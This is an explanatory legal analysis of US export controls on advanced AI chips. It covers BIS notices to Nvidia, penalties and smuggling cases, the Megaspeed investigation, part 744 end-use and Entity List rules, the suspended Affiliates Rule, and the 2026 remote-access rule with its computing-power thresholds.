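In its press release announcing the guidance, BIS first said that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls". It soon replaced this with a line about alerting industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The second version is closer to the law, because General Prohibition Ten applies only if the chip is subject to the EAR and the user knows of a violation. But BIS kept its presumption that the prohibition applies to the named chips, so the change made less practical difference than the new wording suggests.

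China's commerce ministry still objected after the change and warned that anyone carrying out the US measure could be breaking Chinese law. A German carmaker with a plant in Shanghai could therefore face pressure from both governments over a local supplier's Ascend servers. Its position is less clear if it only rents computing power from a Chinese cloud company. It would not then buy or hold the chips, but General Prohibition Ten also covers "use", and the May 2025 guidance does not address remote customers.

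### "Is informed" notices

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a particular company by notifying it. Several sections of part 744 allow this where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use or user. The notice usually comes as a letter. If an official gives it orally, BIS must confirm it in writing within two working days.

After BIS sends a company an "is informed" letter, the company needs a license even if it believes its customer is harmless. In a "red flag" letter, which is weaker, BIS warns that a customer may have diverted goods, and the recipient has to inquire before selling to that customer again.

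On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia, citing the risk of military use. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing five days later and said that about $400 million in sales it had expected to make to China that quarter might need a license. The letter stopped Nvidia's sales and left buyers no time to stockpile. BIS issued its first general rule on advanced chips some six weeks later, in October.

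In October 2023, BIS used another notice to tell Nvidia that the new rule's requirements for several of the company's data center chips applied immediately, rather than after 30 days as scheduled.

On 9 April 2025, BIS gave notice that Nvidia's H20 chip required an export license, even though the published thresholds did not cover it. The requirement applied to exports to China, the other D:5 countries, and companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. Nvidia recorded a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. BIS began granting licenses for the chip that August.

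A letter lets BIS respond to one product without rewriting the control list, but it binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with an equally capable chip can keep selling until it receives a letter too. AMD received its own notice in 2025 for a comparable chip, the MI308. Letters are also a poor substitute for a rule because they are private unless the recipient has to tell its shareholders, so customers and smaller suppliers may not know the requirement exists.

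### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a civil penalty can reach about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from taking part in US exports, which for a server maker may be worse than the fine. *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties* also covers attempts, conspiracies, and negotiating a deal in goods known to be connected with a violation.

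BIS's penalty guidelines give a starting range that depends on how serious the case is and whether the company reported it. For one unlicensed shipment of servers worth $10 million, the ranges are:

| | Company disclosed voluntarily | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as the quality of the company's compliance program. If the company leased the servers instead of selling them, BIS generally uses the value of the lease, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the guidelines.

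A voluntary self-disclosure must go to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement and meet the conditions in § 764.5. It can halve the starting penalty range, but it does not prevent a prosecution. Disclosure also does not by itself make it lawful to keep dealing with the goods. A company that wants to service or move unlawfully exported servers must ask BIS for permission, unless it is returning them to the United States. Since 2024, others who discover a violation have also been able to ask, which could help a data center operator that received unlawfully exported chips.

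### Chip cases in 2025 and 2026

The largest penalties have gone to established companies, in cases that did not involve finished AI chips. Cadence, the chip-design software company in the $140 million case, pleaded guilty over sales connected with a Chinese military university on the Entity List. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay BIS about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

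Most AI chip cases have been prosecutions of individuals and small firms. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, last updated in January 2026, Hsu was on bond awaiting sentencing, and two other men, Yuan and Gong, were in custody and had not been convicted. BIS's later decision to consider licenses for H200 sales to China is no defense to shipping the chips there without a license.

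The following cases began with charges or arrests, which are accusations and not findings:

- In August 2025 the authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California. According to Bloomberg's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025), prosecutors alleged unlicensed shipments of AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s.
- In November 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals and two Americans in Florida over hundreds of Nvidia chips, as Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) reports.
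- In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to sell servers to China. The alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors had not charged the company. One of the other men was a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the indictment, according to The Washington Times (2026).
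- In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over exports of AI servers to China. One worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

In a joint statement with Commerce in November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The departments also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in export control penalties over the Biden administration but did not explain the calculation. The figure seems unlikely to refer to total penalties, since BIS imposed $300 million on the disk drive maker Seagate alone in April 2023.

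BIS has few people for this work. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff, including those who write rules and process applications, and for years only one export control officer based in the region covered Southeast Asia and Australia. In fiscal year 2023 it completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide for all controlled items. Congress raised its budget from $191 million to $235 million for fiscal year 2026, which helps, but the budget is still very small compared with Nvidia's revenue. BIS therefore depends heavily on sellers' own checks, even though sellers have a financial reason not to find problems.

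### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The Megaspeed case concerns how Nvidia and the US government handled a large customer that began as a spinoff from a Chinese gaming business. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* reported allegations involving $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors. Nvidia replied that its checks had shown no sign of diversion and that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China. Former US officials thought Megaspeed's Chinese connections should have ruled out the sales anyway.

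The disagreement is partly about what a customer check has to establish. If Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, that would answer much of the headquarters question, but it would not show who used the chips or whether they stayed where Megaspeed said they were.

According to the departments' joint statement, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The statement does not give the result of the inspection. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

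Megaspeed said it took compliance with US export controls extremely seriously. No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The remote access rule followed within days. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. The timing explains some of the urgency, but the rule addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, whereas Megaspeed is mainly accused of sending chips to China. House Democrats asked Commerce for records on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. The joint statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

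Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, unanimously according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). President Trump had assured the board that Huang's return posed no threat to national security. Hours after the reinstatement, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

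BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say in the rule that a diversion occurred. BIS can list a company because of a risk, without the proof of past conduct that a criminal conviction requires. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that the investigations in Singapore and the United States were continuing.

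*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's listing lacks a footnote that BIS often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made products. Because of this, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. BIS replied that existing rules gave it jurisdiction over such chips. BIS seems to be right about processors in 3A090, because the advanced computing foreign direct product rule now applies worldwide. The missing footnote could matter more for less capable foreign-made parts that are not otherwise subject to the EAR.

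## Prohibited end uses and listed end users

A dealer in Texas needs no license under part 742 to sell 5,000 RTX 4070 Ti gaming cards to a university in Chengdu, because ECCN 3A090 excludes the card. But the same sale needs a license under § 744.23 if the dealer knows the university will link the cards into one large cluster. That section restricts supplies for supercomputers, chip factories and makers of chipmaking equipment. Other sections of part 744 restrict supplies to weapons programs, armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies BIS has listed by name.

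### Supercomputers

BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak speed of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The volume corresponds to 400 racks, each 4 feet by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high, and can include empty space between racks and adjacent floors of a building.

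An RTX 4070 Ti can do about 40 trillion single-precision calculations per second, so 5,000 of them reach 200 petaflops. About 1,500 H100s reach the double-precision threshold, and they would fit in fewer than 50 racks. BIS wrote the definition with scientific machines in mind, but a medium-sized AI cluster now easily meets it.

The February 2025 text of BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers chips in ECCNs 3A001, 3A991, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992, and computers, electronic assemblies and components in 4A003, 4A004, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992. These entries include many standard server processors and graphics cards. They don't include 3A090 or 4A090, presumably because part 742 already requires a license to send those items to China.

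The rule covers a supercomputer that is in Macau or a D:5 country, or on its way there. A seller needs a license if it knows that an item is for building, installing, running or repairing the machine, or for a component that will go into it. If the Chengdu university's cluster is already running, a single replacement processor needs a license. A dealer who knows what the cards are for needs a license even if the original order was split among several dealers.

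The term "system" is harder to apply. BIS defines it as a combination of parts that "operate together to perform a function", and describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of closely coupled cores. If the university put one card in each of 5,000 student computers, the cards would not form a supercomputer. The case would be less clear-cut if a gaming company kept all 5,000 cards in one hall and rented them to separate players, because their shared network could let them work together.

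The definition also has a gap for large AI clusters. An operator could divide its chips between two distant buildings, each below the threshold, and connect them by fiber. Neither building would contain a supercomputer within 41,600 cubic feet, even if the operator used both to train one model. BIS avoided this problem in its November 2026 control on remote access, § 744.24, by counting linked data centers together.

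### Chip factories

The second group of restrictions concerns "advanced-node" chips, which BIS defines separately for each main type:

- logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors;
- NAND flash memory with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM, the working memory in computers, with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometers, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or more than 3,000 vertical connections per die.

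If a plant in Macau or a D:5 country makes any of these, a seller needs a license for *any* item subject to the EAR that it knows the plant will use to develop or make chips. The requirement covers EAR99 goods, such as a standard pump or a drum of cleaning solvent. It also seems to cover supplies for a line making older chips in the same plant, because it applies to any "facility" where advanced production occurs. On a campus with old and new factories, whether a license is needed may depend on where one facility ends and the next begins. A supplier can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

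BIS requires a license for some items when the seller knows that a Chinese plant makes chips but not whether they are advanced. The rule covers items in Category 3 of the control list, other than chips and other components themselves. A supplier of controlled photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used in chipmaking, therefore has to establish that the plant makes only older chips or apply for a license. A supplier of EAR99 solvent doesn't have to do either if it really doesn't know whether the plant makes advanced chips.

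A separate restriction covers chip-design software and technology. It depends on where the chip will be made, regardless of where the designer is. This restriction applies if a design firm in Bangalore uses American software to design a 7-nanometer processor that will be made at a Shanghai factory, but not if the firm has the same processor made in Taiwan.

The license requirement applies regardless of the factory owner's nationality. It covers Samsung's flash memory plant in Xi'an just as it would a Chinese company's, though BIS has a more favorable review policy for plants whose owners are from allied countries. The factory controls don't cover assembly, testing or packaging that doesn't change the chip's technology level.

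### Makers of chipmaking equipment

BIS also restricts supplies to companies that could make Chinese replacements for American, Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. A seller needs a license to send any item on the Commerce Control List to Macau or a D:5 country knowing that the item will be used to develop or produce specified chipmaking equipment or its parts. This requirement doesn't cover EAR99 goods, so it applies to a listed pressure sensor for a Beijing company's etching machine but not to unlisted screws.

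BIS also applies the restriction in other countries if the equipment maker or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Otherwise, a Beijing company could avoid the restriction by building its machines in Penang. The rule applies whether or not the finished machine is subject to the EAR. Some American and allied toolmakers buy parts from factories in China, and BIS has a temporary general license for less sensitive parts made at their direction.

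| § 744.23 | Items | Place | What the seller must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Chips and computers in the listed ECCNs | Supercomputer in or bound for Macau or D:5 | The item is for the supercomputer or a component of it |
| (a)(2)(i) | Anything subject to the EAR | Plant in Macau or D:5 making advanced-node chips | The plant will use the item to develop or make chips |
| (a)(2)(ii) | Category 3 equipment, materials, software and technology | Any chip plant in Macau or D:5 | The item is for chipmaking, even if the node is unknown |
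| (a)(2)(iii) | Chip-design software and technology | Design anywhere, production in Macau or D:5 | The design is for an advanced-node chip |
| (a)(4)(i) | Anything on the control list | Toolmaking in Macau or D:5 | The item is for specified chipmaking equipment |
| (a)(4)(ii) | Anything on the control list | Toolmaking anywhere by a company that meets the headquarters test | The item is for such equipment, and who makes it |

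Paragraph (a)(3) contains the headquarters requirement for advanced computing items. It also requires a license for high-bandwidth memory going to a Chinese-headquartered company outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

### What US persons may not support

These requirements apply to items subject to the EAR, but a Chinese factory can buy a machine with no controlled American content and hire an American to maintain it. Section 744.6 addresses this by restricting the activities of "US persons": American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organized under US law, and anyone physically in the United States.

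The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as of August 2026, requires a US person to get a license to support certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities, or a military-intelligence use or user in China and several other countries. "Support" includes shipping foreign goods and performing any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the prohibited use. A New York bank would need a license to finance a data center for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, even if all the data center's chips were made in China.

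In October 2022, BIS informed all US persons that some work for advanced Chinese chip plants could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, which brought that work under the license requirement in § 744.6. The requirement applies to people who authorize shipments of items not subject to the EAR, deliver them or service them, but not to people who only book the freight or prepare the invoice.

These restrictions are narrower than those on goods. They cover a plant in China that makes advanced-node chips only if its owner or the owner's ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. An American technician may therefore service Dutch equipment at Samsung's Xi'an plant without a license under this paragraph, but American spare parts for the plant need a license under § 744.23.

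In October 2023, BIS added an exclusion based on a person's employer. An individual American who works for a company headquartered in the United States or a trusted country (groups A:5 and A:6) can service a Chinese company's plant without a license, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns most of the employer. An American doing that work for a Chinese toolmaker still needs a license. Freelancers have to apply the test to each client. The exclusion protects allied toolmakers that employ Americans, but it does little to keep American engineers' knowledge out of Chinese plants. BIS seems to have relied on allied governments to control their own companies' work there.

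### Training AI models for weapons or military intelligence

In May 2025 BIS applied the weapons and military-intelligence controls to AI training. According to BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), access to advanced chips for training could enable weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses in Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS gave three situations that may require a license:

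1. A company exports, reexports or transfers chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will train models for a party headquartered in one of those places.
2. Someone transfers chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that they will serve that purpose.
3. A US person provides support or services, knowing that they may assist such training.

The introductory sentence limits all three items to cases where the person knows the *model* will serve a weapons or military-intelligence use or user. Without that condition, the items would cover training a shopping assistant for Alibaba. A data center in Osaka that trained the assistant with no sign of a military purpose would therefore not have needed a license under these items. It might now need one under § 744.24, which depends on how much computing power a Chinese-headquartered customer receives.

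The condition is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the same model can write advertisements or analyze satellite photographs. Suppose DeepSeek asks the Osaka data center to train a model. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told the press that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. One anonymous allegation probably doesn't establish that, but a provider that read it and asked no questions would be in a weaker position than one that had investigated.

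It is also unclear how the second situation applies to ordinary cloud rental. The provider keeps the servers, and BIS has long held that renting them out does not transfer them. BIS seems to treat a change of end use as an in-country transfer, so a provider that starts military work on its own servers may make a "transfer" without handing them to anyone. A provider could object that the statement refers to use "by the transferee", which suggests that a second party receives the chips.

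Any license requirement has to come from the existing sections of part 744, because the statement is not a regulation. Morrison Foerster argues that the statement raises expectations of due diligence, because companies can no longer easily claim they were unaware of the military risk of AI training. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models even if the company had broken no rule. For a data center that depends on American chips, the risk of being listed may matter more than the uncertain license requirement.

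### The Entity List and its footnotes

Section 744.11 and a supplement to part 744 contain the Entity List. A committee led by Commerce, with members from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, can add a company by majority vote. The committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can remove a company only by unanimous vote.

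Each entry specifies which items need a license. For most Chinese technology companies, this is everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods such as office chairs shipped from the United States. The requirement applies if the listed company is the buyer, the end user or a consignee, so a dealer can't avoid it by invoicing an unlisted company and delivering to the listed one.

An ordinary listing does not bring more foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction. If a chip made in Taiwan is not subject to the EAR, a listed company can buy it. For selected companies, BIS extends jurisdiction to more of these goods through numbered footnotes, each linked to its own foreign direct product rule.

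| Footnote | Typical companies | Foreign-made items it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Many chips and other products made with specified US technology, software or equipment |
| 4 | Chinese supercomputing centers and AI companies | A similar range of products |
| 5 | Chinese chip factories and toolmakers | Specified chipmaking equipment |

The Entity List's footnote 1 rule forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020. It covers phone processors, which the later advanced computing product rule does not cover because they are far below the 3A090 thresholds. The footnote 1 rule also covers sales in which Huawei is not the buyer. If a Vietnamese camera maker orders such a chip for a module that Huawei has ordered, the chip's seller needs a license if it knows about Huawei's order.

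In October 2022 BIS added footnote 4 to the entries of 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, and in December 2024 it introduced footnote 5. Section 744.23 exempts items going to footnote 5 companies from its main factory restrictions. These items still need a license under the company's Entity List entry, so the exemption leaves suppliers with one set of conditions to follow instead of two.

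Entity List footnotes let BIS target exports more selectively than a product rule for a whole country. As in Megaspeed's case, they now matter mainly for parts outside ECCN 3A090, such as networking chips, but a company that designs its own AI processor also needs many of those parts.

### Military and military-intelligence buyers

BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) has separate sections for military users (§ 744.21) and military-intelligence users (§ 744.22). Both can apply to a buyer that BIS has not listed, since BIS can't list every military supplier.

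For China, § 744.21 covers a list of less sensitive items that would otherwise usually need no license, including many in 3A991, 4A994 and 5A992. "Military end users" include the armed forces, the national police, and any company whose activities are intended to support military end uses, such as building or maintaining weapons. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but a company that is not on it may still be a military end user.

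Suppose the 5,000 gaming cards go to an animation studio in Chengdu that also makes training simulators for the Chinese air force. A seller that knows the cards are for the simulators has good reason to apply for a license. If they are for a children's film, the end use is civilian, but the studio may still count as a military end *user* because of its other work. The definition sets no minimum share of military business for a company to qualify.

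Section 744.22 covers fewer users than § 744.21 but a wider range of goods. It applies to all items subject to the EAR, including those classified EAR99, if the seller knows they are for a military-intelligence use or organization in a specified country. For example, an office printer for a military-intelligence bureau in Beijing needs a license under § 744.22, but § 744.21 would cover it only if it were on that section's item list.

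Both sections have become more important for AI chips since January 2026, when BIS opened case-by-case review for exports of the H200 to China. Applicants for that review must certify that no end-use or end-user control prohibits the sale. They must also list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries, which makes it harder to treat a Chinese cloud company as the only relevant user.

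### The 50 percent rule for affiliates

BIS has long treated a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries as unlisted unless it lists them too. A listed company could therefore order goods through an unlisted subsidiary, as long as the seller did not know that the goods were going to the parent.

An interim final rule of 30 September 2025, the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies that they owned 50 percent or more, alone or together. According to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), BIS modeled the rule on one the Treasury Department uses for financial sanctions. It covered companies owned by parties on the Entity List and the Military End-User List and, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule, Lifting Restrictions on Restricted Party Affiliates* (2025), by some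 parties under Treasury sanctions.

The case for the rule is that registering a new subsidiary takes days, while BIS can take months to list one. But the rule shifted the work of tracing owners from BIS to exporters, including small firms selling harmless goods, and Chinese ownership records can be hard to obtain.

The rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it, effective 10 November 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China. But the suspension covered listed companies from every country, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically a year later unless BIS acted.

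A few days before the deadline, BIS extended the suspension by two months in a final rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November for publication on 9 November. On the day of publication, China's commerce ministry also extended the suspension of its own measures by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the American extension as part of the trade truce.

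The Affiliates Rule is not in force in early December 2026. It could return on 10 January 2027 or a day later, because BIS's summary extends the suspension "through" 10 January, while the paragraph on effective dates stays the rule "until" that date. Few shipments will depend on the difference, since the 10th is a Sunday, but a seller with a delivery planned for that week has reason to check the buyer's owners now.

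The short extension makes planning difficult. It also weakens the claim that the rule is essential to national security, since the government has twice suspended it for a trade negotiation. A defender of the rule could reply that the agreement also eased Chinese restrictions on minerals that American defense companies need. BIS has said it will consider the public comments in later rulemaking, so the version that eventually applies may be different.

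During the suspension, a buyer's ownership by a listed company is still a warning sign. Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List in November 2026 did not automatically restrict any separately incorporated subsidiary, but a seller to such a subsidiary would still need to find out whether the chips were really for Megaspeed.

### One corporate group under both tests

The Affiliates Rule and the headquarters test can lead to opposite results for companies in the same group. Suppose an unlisted electronics group in Shenzhen owns a Shenzhen chip company that is on the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR. The group and the chip company have stakes in five foreign companies, and a Texas dealer wants to sell H100s and ordinary laptops to each. None of the five is on a list or has a military customer, and part 742 requires no license for their countries.

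| Buyer | Owners | H100s today | Laptops today | Laptops if the Affiliates Rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo cloud company | Unlisted group parent, 100% | License | No license | No license |
| Munich design firm | Listed chip company, 60%; staff, 40% | License | No license | License |
| Osaka joint venture | Listed chip company, 50%; Japanese partner in control, 50% | No license | No license | License |
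| Seoul sensor maker | Listed chip company, 30%; another listed company, 25%; Korean founder in control, 45% | No license | No license | License |
| Stockholm start-up | Listed chip company, 40%; Swedish founders in control, 60% | No license | No license | No license |

The Tokyo company needs a license for H100s because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The Affiliates Rule would not cover it, because the rule applies only to companies at least half owned by listed companies, and the Tokyo company is only a sister of a listed one. The Osaka and Seoul companies do not need a license on the basis of their parents, since neither has a controlling Chinese parent. But listed companies own at least half of each, so if the Affiliates Rule returns, both will need a license for H100s because the listing covers all items.

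The rule also applies through several levels of ownership. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities* describes it as counting shares held by unlisted companies that are themselves subject to the license requirements. If the Osaka venture owned half of a company in Kyoto, the rule would cover the Kyoto company too, although the listed company's economic share in it would be only 25 percent.

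The headquarters test better addresses the concern about Chinese companies getting AI chips abroad, because it covers the Tokyo cloud company without BIS having to list anyone. The ownership test is better suited to keeping all kinds of goods from a particular company that BIS distrusts. The Shenzhen chip company could avoid the ownership test by selling one percent of the Osaka venture to an unlisted buyer, since cutting its share to 49 percent would end the automatic restriction. To avoid the headquarters test, the Tokyo company's owner would have to give up control or genuinely move its own headquarters, so a similar sale would not be enough.

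## Remote access to chips in foreign data centers

The Tokyo cloud company needs a license to buy H100s because its parent is in Shenzhen. Until November 2026, the parent could easily rent H100s from a Japanese-owned data center instead. Those chips stayed in Japan and belonged to a Japanese company, so an ordinary rental needed no license. The remote access rule added § 744.24, which covers such rentals above a certain size.

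### Is renting out computing power an export?

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. A cloud customer sends data and instructions and gets results back, and the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly considered that letting foreigners remotely use commercial software on US servers was not an export if they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

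Cloud services remained subject to some controls after the 2009 opinion. A provider that sent controlled software to a customer was still exporting it, and § 744.6 still barred US persons from knowingly serving a weapons program.

The opinion mattered little for chip controls until companies began training AI models on rented chips. A Chinese company that trains a model on H100s in Malaysia can download the same weights it would have got from H100s in Beijing. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed built a business selling computing power from its data centers to Chinese technology groups.

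### Attempts to change the result

In July 2023 members of the House of Representatives proposed the CLOUD AI Act, which would have stopped US persons from supporting Chinese companies' remote use of chips covered by 3A090 and 4A090. That October BIS wrote that China might use cloud services to undermine the chip controls, and asked for comments on what to do about it.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large AI models. The rule would have given the government information without requiring a license. In January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

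The main bill in Congress is the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026. The bill would let BIS control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, as it already can exports, reexports and in-country transfers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December 2026 article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed the bill among the legislation to come.

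By August 2026, Commerce was reportedly planning its own rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the plan a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" and said industry might see it in September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later reported that the department was close to finishing the rule.

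Officials and analysts disagree about how willing Commerce was to issue the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a party to the dispute, said his department and others had pressed for action for months while Commerce obstructed it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations inferred from the press release, which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". The credit line is odd, but The Information's account suggests that Commerce was at least working on a rule by the end.

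BIS regulates remote access through its existing power over chip deliveries and changes of use, rather than waiting for Congress to give it power over remote access itself. Section 744.24 requires a license to deliver the chips or change their use when the person responsible knows that they will provide computing power to certain customers. This approach avoids some of the doubt about BIS's authority, but it causes difficulties with chips that were in place before the rule, as explained below.

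### When a license is required

According to the preamble to BIS's rule and Morrison Foerster's description of the new section, a license is necessary when all of the following are true:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers a covered item.
2. That person knows at the time that the item will be used in a data center.
3. The data center will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
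4. The computing power exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12 million.

The covered items are those in 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory) and 4A090, the matching ".z" items, and related software and technology. The H20 is outside 3A090, so a data center could rent out thousands of H20s without its supplier needing a license under § 744.24.

The knowledge condition protects a supplier that checks its customer and is deceived. A server maker that sells 2,000 H100s to an Osaka data center with only Japanese customers doesn't violate the section if the operator signs a Chinese tenant a year later. The operator then needs the license, because it is changing the chips' use.

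BIS applies the control to data centers "wherever located", but sales inside the United States are not exports. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can therefore lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

The headquarters test applies to the customer, so the user's location does not matter. An American bank's office in Shanghai can rent 5,000 H100s in Osaka without triggering § 744.24, but a Chinese bank's office in New York cannot. The test concerns companies, so Chinese citizens who rent a few chips should not count toward the threshold unless they are acting for a company.

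### The threshold in chips

TPP measures one chip's arithmetic performance, and aggregate TPP adds up the scores of many. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

Access to 757 H100s is below the threshold, while 758 exceed it by 656 points. Operators usually install H100s in servers of eight, so it takes 95 servers to exceed the threshold.

The table gives the same calculation for newer chips, using the manufacturers' figures for dense operations.

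| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,920 | 574 |
| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200, per processor | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 | 301 |
| GB300, per processor | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 processors. Two racks have a combined TPP of 8.64 million and three have 12.96 million, so an operator needs a license to rent three racks to a Chinese company, but not to rent it two.

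With Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, a single rack may be enough. Nvidia rates each processor at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for running models. A rack of 72 processors would have a TPP of about 10.1 million at the training rate and 14.4 million at the rate for running models. TPP uses the theoretical peak for dense matrices, so an operator would have to find out what Nvidia's higher figure measures.

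Whether this threshold is low depends on the model. DeepSeek reported that it used about 2.8 million H800 hours to train V3, and the H800's processing power for such work is the same as the H100's. On 757 H100s, that would take about five months:

2,788,000 hours ÷ 757 chips ÷ 24 = 153 days

A Chinese company could therefore train a model like V3 on rented chips without exceeding the threshold, if it was willing to wait. Under the same threshold, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level that BIS used in its short-lived entry for model weights, would take more than ten years at 16 bits if the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed. The threshold is thus much more restrictive for companies competing at the frontier than for others.

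TPP is a rate, so renting chips for longer does not raise it. By that logic, a company could rent 700 H100s for three years and stay below the threshold, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a weekend.

### Counting customers and linked data centers

Operators also need to know whether to count customers separately or together. If an operator rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups, no single customer comes near the threshold, but together they have access to a TPP of 15.8 million. In the preamble, BIS refers to access for "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators to consider keeping computing power for Chinese-headquartered customers separate from the rest. A cautious operator would add the ten together until BIS says otherwise.

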